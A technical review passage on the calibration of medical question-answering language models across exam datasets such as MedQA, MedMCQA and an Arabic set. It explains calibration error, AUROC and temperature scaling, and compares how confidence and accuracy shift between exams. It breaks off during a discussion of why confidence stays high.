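# Calibration of medical question-answering models across exam datasets, and confident errors on high-severity questions

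## Confidence, calibration and the medical exam datasets

Researchers often test language models on medical exam questions because they come with an answer key and a computer can mark thousands of them quickly. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Researchers can also obtain a confidence for each answer, which is an estimated probability that the answer is correct. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Much of this work uses two collections of questions, MedQA from the US medical licensing exam and MedMCQA from Indian entrance exams for specialist training.

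One MedMCQA question asks what the drug filgrastim treats. The options are neutropenia (a shortage of the white blood cells that fight bacteria), neutrophilia (an excess of those cells), anemia and polycythemia (an excess of red blood cells). The right answer is neutropenia, but PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, picked polycythemia. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, lists this among the model's errors but doesn't report its confidence in the answer, so suppose it was 99%.

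A confident error is a wrong answer whose confidence is at or above a stated cut-off, such as 0.8. A reader who knows that PubMedBERT got at best 47% of the test questions right, and who sees only its answer "polycythemia", has good reason to look the drug up. Showing 99% confidence beside the answer gives the reader a reason not to check, which leaves them worse off because the answer needed checking.

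Such errors can be very common. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,816 MedMCQA questions. This open model has about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its confidence was above 0.99 on 68.9% of the questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right. The model was therefore wrong with more than 99% confidence on nearly a quarter of all the questions. Too little confidence is also a fault, though a safer one. Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, note that excessive uncertainty makes a system hard to use.

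### Where a confidence comes from

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the prompt ends by asking for a letter from A to D, four of those probabilities belong to the four options. Mariya rescaled these four to add up to 1, then took the letter with the largest share as the model's answer and that share as its confidence. This method takes little compute because the model runs once per question and generates no text.

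The rescaling hides how much probability the letters had to begin with. When Mariya tried three endings for the Qwen prompt on 50 questions, all the probability went to the letters with two of them, but only 26% did with the third. With Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a model built for Arabic, about half the probability on Arabic questions went to Arabic spellings of the letters or to other tokens. Counting the Arabic spellings changed the chosen option on 35% of the 4,927 questions. So an option's probability depends partly on how the researcher measures it.

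Another method is to ask the model for a percentage. Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason through each question in five steps and finish with an answer and a confidence score. On 250 MedQA questions, its stated confidence averaged 0.90, but 54.4% of its answers were right. The questions were deliberately hard, because Martinez kept only those on which four differently prompted copies of the model disagreed. It is not settled whether stated percentages are better calibrated than option probabilities. According to Martinez, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that they were for chat models such as GPT-4 on general questions, while Xiong and colleagues (2024) found stated percentages too high and found no way of asking that worked best across tasks.

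A researcher can also run the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often each answer comes up. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, did this with Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and took the most frequent answer as final. That answer's share of the samples can serve as a confidence, so if eight samples out of ten give option B, the confidence is 0.8. This requires ten runs instead of one, and a model that repeats the same mistake in every sample gets a confidence of 1.

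The three methods can give different confidence scores for the same answer, so a calibration result depends on both the model and the method used to measure its confidence.

### Measuring the match

The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare accuracy with mean confidence inside each bin, and average the differences, giving bigger bins more weight:

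$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin.

Take 100 answers. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 42 of those are right, which is 70%. The other forty have confidence 0.5, and 18 of those are right, which is 45%. The differences are 0.20 and 0.05, so

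$$\mathrm{ECE}=0.6\times0.20+0.4\times0.05=0.14.$$

A simpler measure is the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole set. In the example, mean confidence is 0.74 and accuracy is 0.60, so the gap is 0.14. This equals the ECE because confidence is too high in both bins. If 22 of the forty were right instead of 18, accuracy in that bin would be 0.55 and confidence there would be too low by 0.05. The ECE would still be 0.14, but overall accuracy would rise to 0.64 and the gap would drop to 0.10, because underconfidence in one bin would cancel some of the overconfidence in the other.

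The same cancelling can happen inside a bin. If all 100 of those answers go into one wide bin, the ECE itself falls to 0.10, even though the model has not changed. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* that ECE is sensitive to binning and can rank models wrongly. Mariya used 15 bins and Martinez used five, so their ECE values are not strictly comparable.

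One measure that needs no bins is the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities averaged over questions. Lower is better. In the form Mariya used, spreading the probability evenly over four options scores 0.75. Qwen scored 0.806 on MedMCQA despite getting 56% of the questions right, so by this measure its probabilities were worse than an even spread.

Discrimination, which none of the above shows, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The original 100 answers contain 60 right and 40 wrong, which makes 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 924 pairs, and 1,152 are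 ties, so AUROC is (924 + 576) / 2,400, or 0.625.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to discriminate between its correct and incorrect answers. For example, if a model gets 60% of questions right and reports a confidence of 0.60 on every one, all its answers fall into one bin where confidence matches accuracy, so the ECE is zero. On a fresh set of questions, accuracy would vary a little and the ECE would be close to zero. The AUROC is 0.5 because every correct answer has the same confidence as every incorrect one. The confidence scores reflect the model's overall accuracy but don't help a reader decide which answers to check.

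Discrimination matters most when a model may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those questions. When Mariya kept only the 20% of MedMCQA questions on which Qwen was most confident, selective accuracy was 90%, compared with 56% on the full set. Making the same selection for Jais raised its accuracy from 37% to 55%. Qwen's AUROC on these questions was 0.734 and Jais's was 0.600.

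### Temperature scaling

The most common repair for overconfidence adjusts a single number. Before a model's scores become probabilities, divide them all by a temperature $T$:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_k$ is the score of option $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. With $T=1$ nothing changes. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Four scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 come out like this:

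| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability at $T=1$ | 0.831 | 0.112 | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| Probability at $T=2$ | 0.579 | 0.213 | 0.129 | 0.078 |

The answer is still A, but its confidence has dropped from 83% to 58%. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which option scores highest, so accuracy stays the same.

Choosing $T$ requires questions with known answers. Researchers usually choose the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood, a loss that grows steeply as the right option's probability approaches zero. Mariya, who credits the method to Guo and colleagues (2017), fitted $T$ on half of the MedMCQA questions and measured ECE on the other half, over 20 random splits. The average fitted temperature for Qwen was 8.7, a very large correction, and its ECE fell from 0.388 to 0.068. For Jais it was 3.4, and ECE fell from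 0.244 to 0.042.

After temperature scaling, Jais looks like the better model on ECE alone, largely because it resembles the hypothetical model that gives every answer the same confidence. In the split whose bins Mariya lists, 77% of Jais's scaled confidences fell in two bins centred near 0.28 and 0.35, not far above the 25% accuracy expected from random guessing. Scaling brought Jais's confidence closer to its accuracy but did not improve its discrimination between right and wrong answers. Both halves of each split came from the same dataset, so these figures do not measure how well the scaling transfers to a different exam.

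### Four question sets

Besides MedQA and MedMCQA, calibration studies often use PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test. The test set sizes follow the split Singhal and colleagues used, with the exact MedMCQA count from Pal and colleagues.

| Dataset | Origin | Test questions | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US part | US medical licensing exam, real and mock | 1,273 | 4 or 5 options |
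| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams | 6,150 | 4 options |
| PubMedQA | Titles and abstracts of research papers | 500 | Yes, no or maybe |
| MMLU, medical part | Free practice material in six subjects | 1,089 | 4 options |

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected MedQA from exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. *Medmarks* (2026), a recent benchmark suite for medical models, uses only the 12,723 US questions, and "MedQA" below refers to those. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph, as did 98 of the 100 questions that Jin, Pan and colleagues sampled. One describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination, gives his travel and sexual history, vital signs and urine tests, and asks for the most likely cause (chlamydia). Many questions ask for a treatment or a mechanism instead of a diagnosis, so the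 model has to work out the diagnosis first.

MedMCQA is far bigger, with 193,155 questions over 21 subjects. Candidates for the exams already hold a medical degree and are competing for specialist training. The filgrastim question is fairly typical in that it is one line long and tests one fact. Other questions present short patient cases, compare drugs or require arithmetic. Pal and colleagues split the dataset by exam. The training questions come from mock and online tests, the development questions from the NEET PG entrance exam, and the test questions from another entrance exam, AIIMS PG. This matters for studies of how models perform when the exam changes, because training on one part of MedMCQA and testing on another already involves a change of exam.

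*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from the titles of research papers, not from an exam. An example is whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm). The model gets the abstract without its conclusion and must answer yes, no or maybe. This tests reading, mostly of numbers, since 96.5% of a sample of 200 questions needed reasoning about quantities. Two annotators with medical training labelled 1,000 questions, half of them for testing, and 55.2% of the answers are "yes". A program that always answered "yes" at 55.2% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on that set but have no discrimination. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) uses a version without the abstract, which tests a different skill because the system has to find the evidence itself.

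In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects collected from free online material. They found that the average confidence of GPT-3, the largest model they tested, could differ from its accuracy by up to 24%. Singhal and colleagues later selected the medical subset, which covers anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. Its questions vary widely. Professional medicine, which makes up a quarter of the subset's test questions, consists of US licensing-exam practice questions and reads much like MedQA, while college medicine includes a question on the main factors behind success in sport.

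### What counts as a change of domain

When researchers fit a model or its calibration on one dataset and use it on another, the first is the source exam and the second is the target exam. Calibration drift is the change in calibration error between them. Domain shift is the difference in their questions that might cause this drift, whether in content, form, difficulty or the population the exam serves. A new prompt or a new way of measuring confidence can also change calibration error, but that is a change in measurement, not domain.

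The most visible difference between the datasets is their subject mix. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) lists dentistry as the largest subject in the MedMCQA test set, with 19.6% of questions, ahead of obstetrics and gynaecology with 8.7% and surgery with 8.2%. Dentistry made up 30% of the 2,816 questions that Mariya used from the development set. MedQA comes from a licensing exam for physicians, where a large share of dental questions would be out of place. The mix matters because a model's accuracy can vary by subject. PubMedBERT's accuracy on the MedMCQA test set ranged from 39% in pediatrics to 67% in psychiatry, so changing the proportions would have changed its overall accuracy even if every subject stayed exactly as hard.

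The datasets differ even more sharply in the form of their questions. Martinez reports an average of 109 words for MedQA questions and 15 for MedMCQA stems (the question without its options). The MedMCQA figure covers only the questions on which the copies of Qwen disagreed, but the full dataset is similar. Pal and colleagues count an average of 12.7 tokens per question in MedMCQA and 116.6 in MedQA. A model answering a long case has to pick out the relevant findings and combine them, while a one-line question gives it little to reason from, so its answer depends on whether it knows the fact.

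Which dataset is harder depends on the model being tested. The best system in the original MedQA paper reached 36.7%, and the best in the original MedMCQA paper reached 47%, so MedQA looked harder. Flan-PaLM later reversed that order, scoring 67.6% on MedQA and 57.6% on MedMCQA. The comparison is rough because the early results came from different systems, but it is enough to show that claims about which dataset is harder should specify the model.

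The wrong options affect a model's confidence too, because the option probabilities sum to one. Removing a tempting wrong option shifts its probability to the remaining options, including the right answer. Jin, Pan and their co-workers deleted one wrong option at random from each US question to leave four, while Singhal and colleagues describe a version with four or five. Some option lists are faulty. One MedMCQA question on the drug of choice for American trypanosomiasis, as Pal and colleagues print it, lists miltefosine once and amphotericin three times, and only the last amphotericin counts as correct. A model's confidence in any single letter could not mean much on that question. The position of the right answer also varies. In Mariya's MedMCQA questions it was A 33.7% of the time and D only 18.3%, so a model that favours one letter would do better or worse depending on the dataset.

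Exam datasets in different languages usually differ in other ways too. In the mainland Chinese part of MedQA, 25 of 100 sampled questions were patient cases, compared with 98 in the US part, so a comparison between them involves a change in question form as well as language. Mariya found that both models were less accurate and more overconfident on Arabic questions than on MedMCQA, but the two sets also differ in subject, level and number of options, and Mariya does not attribute the results to language. MedMCQA and MedQA share a language but differ in most other ways, including the country whose doctors the exam is meant to select. Pal and colleagues removed questions containing the word "India", which may have taken out some of the local content, but a keyword filter will not catch a disease just because it is more common there.

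## How confidence and accuracy move when the exam changes

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so it changes between two exams only if one of those two numbers changes. With $\Delta$ standing for the value on the target exam minus the value on the source exam,

$$\Delta\,\text{gap}=\Delta\,\text{mean confidence}-\Delta\,\text{accuracy}.$$

The gap between a model's mean confidence and its accuracy (confidence minus accuracy) can change when the exam does. If the model scores ten points lower on a new exam and its mean confidence also falls by ten points, the gap stays the same. If its confidence doesn't change, the gap grows by ten points. When the new exam is easier for an overconfident model and its confidence doesn't change, the model looks better calibrated, although its confidence is no more sensitive to its mistakes than before.

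Working the identity takes four numbers, accuracy and mean confidence on each exam, and many studies report only accuracy and ECE, or ECE alone. ECE is still some help, because it is never smaller than the size of the gap, in which overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel:

$$|\text{gap}|=\left|\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\right|\le \mathrm{ECE}.$$

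When a model is overconfident in every bin on both exams, its expected calibration error (ECE) on each exam equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. The change in ECE between exams is then the change in that gap, and adding ECE to accuracy gives the mean confidence.

### MedMCQA and an Arabic question set

Mariya reports all four numbers for two models. Its second dataset consists of 4,927 questions from MedAraBench, a collection of Arabic medical-school questions. Most have four options, and about a fifth have five. For both datasets, the instruction to the model was in English, while the questions and options stayed in the dataset's language. Both models ran in compressed 4-bit form, and the confidence figures come from the probabilities they assigned to the options.

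| Model | Measure | MedMCQA | MedAraBench | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | 0.561 | 0.430 | −0.131 |
| | Mean confidence | 0.948 | 0.916 | −0.032 |
| | Overconfidence gap | 0.387 | 0.486 | +0.099 |
| | AUROC | 0.734 | 0.646 | −0.088 |
| Jais-adapted-7B | Accuracy | 0.369 | 0.308 | −0.061 |
| | Mean confidence | 0.611 | 0.618 | +0.007 |
| | Overconfidence gap | 0.242 | 0.310 | +0.068 |
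| | AUROC | 0.600 | 0.579 | −0.021 |

Qwen's confidence fell by about a quarter as much as its accuracy, so the gap between the two grew by about three quarters of the drop in accuracy. Jais's confidence rose slightly while its accuracy fell, so its gap grew by slightly more than the drop in accuracy. The ECE values Mariya measured (0.386 and 0.486 for Qwen, 0.242 and 0.309 for Jais) match the gaps to within rounding, which means both models were overconfident across nearly the whole range of confidence.

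About four fifths of each model's gap on the Arabic questions was already present on MedMCQA. Qwen's ECE was 0.486 on the Arabic questions, but the change of exam added only 0.099 of that. Its confidence was already badly off in English, so a reader who saw only the Arabic figure could wrongly conclude that the problem was specific to Arabic.

Qwen was somewhat less confident on the harder questions. Its confidence was above 0.99 on 68.9% of MedMCQA questions and 54.6% of the Arabic questions. But only 52.0% of those near-certain Arabic answers were right, so Qwen was wrong with more than 99% confidence on 26.2% of the Arabic questions, slightly more than the 23.7% on MedMCQA.

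Accuracy on the fifth of questions where Qwen was most confident fell from 90% to 65%, about twice the fall over all questions. Qwen's AUROC also fell, by well more than sampling error. The 95% intervals for Jais's AUROC overlap, so its discrimination may not have changed. Jais is also weaker evidence because its confidence partly reflects a preference for one letter. It chose option C on 49% of the MedMCQA questions and 60% of the Arabic ones, though C was right less than a quarter of the time on both.

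Nobody can tell from this comparison what caused the drop in accuracy, because language, subject and level all changed together. The largest subjects in the Arabic set are anatomy and chemistry/physics, rather than dentistry. MedAraBench also draws more on the easier years of medical school, so its level alone might have made it easier than a postgraduate entrance exam. Language plausibly contributed to the drop, since Zhou and colleagues (2025), whom Mariya cites, found worse calibration outside English in several families of models. Abouzahir and colleagues (2026) machine-translated MedAraBench into English, and Mariya proposes running both models on that version, which would keep subject, level and options the same.

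Comparing different years of the same exam can also help narrow down the cause. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) does this with four open models on the Spanish exam for specialist training. It compares results on older exams, whose questions have circulated publicly for years, with results on the 2025 exam, which candidates sat after all four models were released. Language and country can't explain a difference between the years. The difference could arise because the older questions were in the models' training data, which would raise accuracy on those exams without making the models any better at medicine.

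Koto and colleagues (2024), according to Mariya, found a correlation above 0.9 between confidence and accuracy across the 40 tasks of ArabicMMLU, a set of Arabic school-exam questions. One of their three models was an earlier Jais chat model. This result can be consistent with the table above, because a correlation measures whether two numbers rise and fall together, not whether they change by the same amount. If confidence fell by a quarter of a point for every point of accuracy lost, the correlation would be perfect, but the gap would still grow by three quarters of a point for each point lost.

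### From MedMCQA to MedQA

Mariya fitted neither model to MedMCQA before testing it on Arabic questions, so that study compares two exams but doesn't test transfer from one to the other. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in *MedBayes-Lite* by running MedMCQA-tuned versions of PubMedBERT and BioBERT on 3,683 MedMCQA questions and 973 MedQA questions. Both models are encoders, which score the options instead of writing an answer, and each has around 110 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as Qwen2.5-7B. The figures below come from the paper's revised version and describe the models without the MedBayes-Lite layer, which recalibrates a model and withholds its less confident answers.

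| Model | Measure | MedMCQA | MedQA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | ECE | 0.255 | 0.325 | +0.070 |
| | Coverage at 0.7 | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0 |
| | Selective accuracy at 0.7 | 0.571 | 0.437 | −0.134 |
| BioBERT | ECE | 0.317 | 0.410 | +0.093 |
| | Coverage at 0.7 | 0.508 | 0.486 | −0.022 |
| | Selective accuracy at 0.7 | 0.457 | 0.288 | −0.169 |

The 0.7 in the table is not a 70% probability. Hossain and colleagues define the cut-off on a score built from entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the options:

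$$\text{score}=1+\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k.$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$ among the $K$ options, and the sum is the entropy with its sign reversed. The score is 0 when probability is spread evenly across the options and 1 when it is all on one option. With four options, the cut-off score of 0.7 corresponds to a top probability between about 0.85 and 0.91, depending on how the remainder is divided among the other three.

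PubMedBERT's uncorrected coverage, the share of questions it answered at or above the confidence cut-off, was the same on both exams, but those answers were much less accurate on MedQA. Of the 973 MedQA questions, it answered about 526 at or above the cut-off and got about 296 of those wrong. Hossain and colleagues also plot the models' predictive uncertainty, which rises on MedQA even though PubMedBERT's coverage did not change.

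BioBERT was right on 28.8% of the MedQA answers that passed the cut-off, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. About 473 answers passed, so sampling error alone is around four points either way. A different cut-off would probably not have helped much, because BioBERT's error rate averaged over every possible level of coverage was 0.724, about the same as the 0.712 at this cut-off.

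We can't apply the identity exactly here because the tables don't include mean confidence, but we can make a good estimate for PubMedBERT on MedMCQA. Its accuracy was 0.465 and its calibration curve was well below the line of perfect agreement, so its mean confidence was probably about 0.465 + 0.255 = 0.72. For MedQA, we have to use coverage as a proxy for confidence. Coverage didn't change and selective accuracy fell by 0.134, so the drift very likely came from accuracy.

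It is less clear how much of that drift is due to the transfer. The experiment includes no PubMedBERT tuned on MedQA, which would show how well a model of this size can do when trained on the target exam. That model might also have done poorly, since the best system in the original MedQA paper reached only 36.7% accuracy. MedQA may be too hard for models this small, whatever exam they train on. The study also covers only one pair of exams in one direction, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. The paper's figure of 21% for confident errors on high-severity questions comes from the same transfer and has the same limits.

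The same paper also reports the opposite result. Hossain and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 200 questions from each dataset and measured its confidence both by agreement among repeated samples and by asking the model to state it. The last column below is accuracy plus ECE, which equals mean confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin.

| Confidence measure | Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
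|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | MedMCQA | 0.495 | 0.484 | 0.979 |
| | MedQA | 0.685 | 0.307 | 0.992 |
| Stated by the model | MedMCQA | 0.480 | 0.355 | 0.835 |
| | MedQA | 0.690 | 0.167 | 0.857 |

Qwen was about 20 points more accurate on MedQA than on MedMCQA, and its calibration error was about 18 points lower. With 200 questions per exam, each accuracy could be off by about seven points, which is too little to explain the difference. If the last column is roughly right, Qwen's confidence barely changed between the exams under either measure. Moving from MedMCQA to MedQA made calibration worse for the two encoders and better for Qwen, and in both cases calibration error moved in the opposite direction from accuracy. Describing MedQA as the exam that makes models overconfident would therefore be wrong.

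### Stated confidence and token probability on five exams

The widest comparison of exams is by Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They used 2,522 MedQA questions to test nine models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and the small Phi-3-Mini. They then repeated the test on 2,797 questions from MedMCQA, 3,413 from the mainland Chinese part of MedQA, 2,808 from its Taiwanese part and 1,079 from a French set. Each model was asked for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the probability of the letter's token but, unlike Mariya, did not rescale it over the options.

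On the US questions, accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Phi-3-Mini to 89% for GPT-4o, but every model's typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100. GPT-3.5's was 100, although only 60% of its answers were right. Stated confidence also distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.70. Token probability did better for every model, with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.87. A cut-off of 98 on stated confidence let through 91% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, compared with 37% for a cut-off on token probability.

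Token probabilities were also too high relative to accuracy. Bentegeac and colleagues measured calibration with a variant of expected calibration error (ECE) that adapts its bins to the distribution of the probabilities. The error was below 0.10 for GPT-4o and above 0.40 for Phi-3-Mini.

On the other four exams, stated confidence again stayed high, token probability was still the better guide, and the small models were still poorly calibrated. If a model states a confidence of 90 to 100 on every exam, its confidence changes little, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows or shrinks by roughly the change in accuracy.

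Token probability did become much less useful on the mainland Chinese questions. Its AUROC was 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.73 for Llama 3.1-8b on the US questions, but 0.56 and 0.59 on the Chinese ones. These drops are several times larger than the effect of adding three worked examples to the prompt on the US questions, which raised AUROC by 0.04 for GPT-3.5 and 0.03 for Llama 3.1-8b and made no significant difference for the other models. However, the two exams also differ in language and question format.

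The steps of the US licensing exam share a language and format, but the first tests basic science and the later ones test clinical knowledge. Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference in the AUROC of token probability between the first step and the later ones for any of the nine models. Several of the printed confidence intervals don't contain their own estimates, so the exact values aren't reliable. A change in content from basic science to clinical medicine apparently doesn't have to reduce discrimination when language and format stay the same. The test doesn't show whether the gap between confidence and accuracy changed.

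### Newer models

The evidence on more recent models comes from one exam. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties and gave all 2,000 to six commercial models. They asked each model for an answer with an explanation, then used a second prompt to show it that answer and ask how certain it was, from 0 to 100.

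| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

These errors are far smaller than the 0.355 that Hossain and colleagues measured for Qwen's stated confidence on the same dataset. Higher accuracy accounts for much of the difference, because a model that is right nine times out of ten can't be overconfident by more than ten points on average, even if it states 100% every time. Accuracy doesn't account for all of it, since Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but worse calibrated.

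The closest this study comes to a change of exam is its comparison between specialties. Averaged over the six models, ECE was lowest in dermatology (0.041), where accuracy was highest. It was highest in social and preventive medicine (0.141), where accuracy was lowest and the models were consistently overconfident. So in these newer models too, confidence seems to have fallen less than accuracy on the questions that were hardest for them. Mariya reports that Testoni and Calixto (2026) also found that the reliability of ten open models varied with specialty and question type.

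The size of the difference between specialties is uncertain. With 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that gets 90% right would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 by chance alone, depending on how many bins its answers fall into. The dermatology figure is therefore about as low as this test could be expected to show. Boie and colleagues also averaged each model's ECE over specialties, so the figures in the table include some of this noise and may be higher than an ECE computed once on all 2,000 questions.

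GPT-4o appears in several of these studies, but comparing its results across them may not isolate the effect of the exam. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested it on 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams in five specialties, each in its original wording and two paraphrases. It was 73.8% accurate with a mean confidence of 63%, making it underconfident by about 11 points. On MedQA, Bentegeac and colleagues found it 89% accurate, with a typical stated confidence of at least 90. If the difference is attributed to the change from MedQA to the licensing exams, confidence fell by at least 27 points while accuracy fell by 15, the opposite of the pattern in the other comparisons.

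The prompts are a more likely explanation. Omar and colleagues asked models to divide 100% confidence among the four options, so any confidence given to the other options lowered the figure for the chosen answer. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for one rating of one answer. Even on the same exam with the same prompt, some models were underconfident and others overconfident. On the questions where GPT-4o was underconfident, Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with a mean confidence of 75.5%. Comparisons across exams therefore need to use the same model, prompt and confidence measure, but results collected from separate papers rarely do.

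MedMCQA and MedQA are also becoming less useful as a pair for testing the best models. According to Martinez, recent frontier models score above 90% on MedQA and markedly lower on MedMCQA, but GPT-5 scored 91.1% on MedMCQA in Boie's sample, which leaves little difference. If a model scores above 90% on both exams, its accuracy changes by less than ten points between them, and that change can't shift the gap between confidence and accuracy by more than the same amount. Testing whether confidence drops along with accuracy requires questions that the model often gets wrong.

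Two studies report a loss of discrimination on harder questions. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested models with four and seven billion parameters that answer questions about medical images. On MedXpertQA, which requires several steps of clinical reasoning, the models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, whichever method the researchers used to improve it. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), which compared five confidence signals drawn from option probabilities, agreement among samples and stated confidence, reports an AUROC of about 0.5 under what it calls an extreme difficulty shift in biomedical questions. The paper contrasts this with Hu and colleagues' observation that the ranking of answers by confidence survives a change of domain better than the confidence values do. Both findings could be right if the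 ranking holds up under moderate shifts and fails under severe ones. Mariya's result for Qwen, where AUROC fell from 0.734 to 0.646, would be an intermediate case.

No published study appears to measure calibration on two medical exams for any frontier model released in 2026. Boie's study used only MedMCQA, and its newest models came out in 2025. Running the study's two prompts on a harder set such as MedXpertQA, and reporting mean confidence next to accuracy, would be enough to apply the identity to a current model.

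## Why confidence stays high when accuracy falls

A model's accuracy usually changes much more than its confidence from one exam to another. At least five mechanisms could explain this, and several may operate at once. Most of the relevant experiments were about something other than a change of exam, so much of the evidence is indirect.

### Option probabilities compare only the listed options

A confidence read from option probabilities depends on the differences between the options' scores. Adding the same number $c$ to every score changes nothing, because $e^c$ cancels:

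$$\frac{e^{z_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}}=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each score measured how strongly a model associates an option with the question. Here are two questions, one on a subject the model has learned well and one on a subject it barely knows:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, well-learned subject | 9 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Scores, barely known subject | 1 | −2 | −2.5 | −3 |
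| Probability in both cases | 0.910 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.017 |

On the subject the model barely knows, the association with A is weak and might come from a single word that A shares with the question. But the other associations are even weaker, so A gets 91%, the same as on the subject the model has learned well. The 91% means only that A scored well above B, C and D. On a harder exam, confidence drops only if the scores move closer together. If a wrong option leads by as much as the right one used to, accuracy falls while confidence stays the same.

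In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer in 500 MedMCQA questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." GPT-4o chose the replacement 38% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%; otherwise they chose a wrong option. The probability of the chosen option still averaged 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.91 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models did not spread probability roughly evenly across the options. The results for the unaltered questions include only the confidence the models stated, so it isn't clear how much replacing the right answer lowered the option probabilities, if at all.

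Two small open models behaved differently, with average confidence of 0.66 for Mistral-7B and only 0.28 for Llama-3-8B, barely above the 0.25 that an even spread across four options would give. Llama's figure could reflect real uncertainty, or it could come from how the researchers read the scores, since Mariya's tests showed how much changing the end of the prompt can affect them. Either way, comparing listed options can produce high confidence without knowledge, but does not always do so.

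This explanation also doesn't cover confidence that a model states in words, because a stated 95% is not calculated from the option scores by a formula. In the same test, Llama stated an average confidence of 97%.

### Familiar wording can trigger a familiar answer

Language models learn from text in which certain words regularly appear together. In medical writing, a patient on an anticoagulant (a blood thinner) who has neurological symptoms often turns out to have a brain bleed. If a question contains those cues plus one detail that rules out a bleed, a model may still give the usual answer with its usual confidence. In people, psychologists call this the *Einstellung* effect, in which a habitual solution gets in the way of a better one.

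In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions to provoke this error. One describes a patient on an anticoagulant who has no brain, so can't have a brain bleed. Others give a test result just past the usual cut-off for treatment, in a context where that cut-off doesn't apply. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information. The questions require only basic medical knowledge, and each was included only if at least two of three physicians thought a medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

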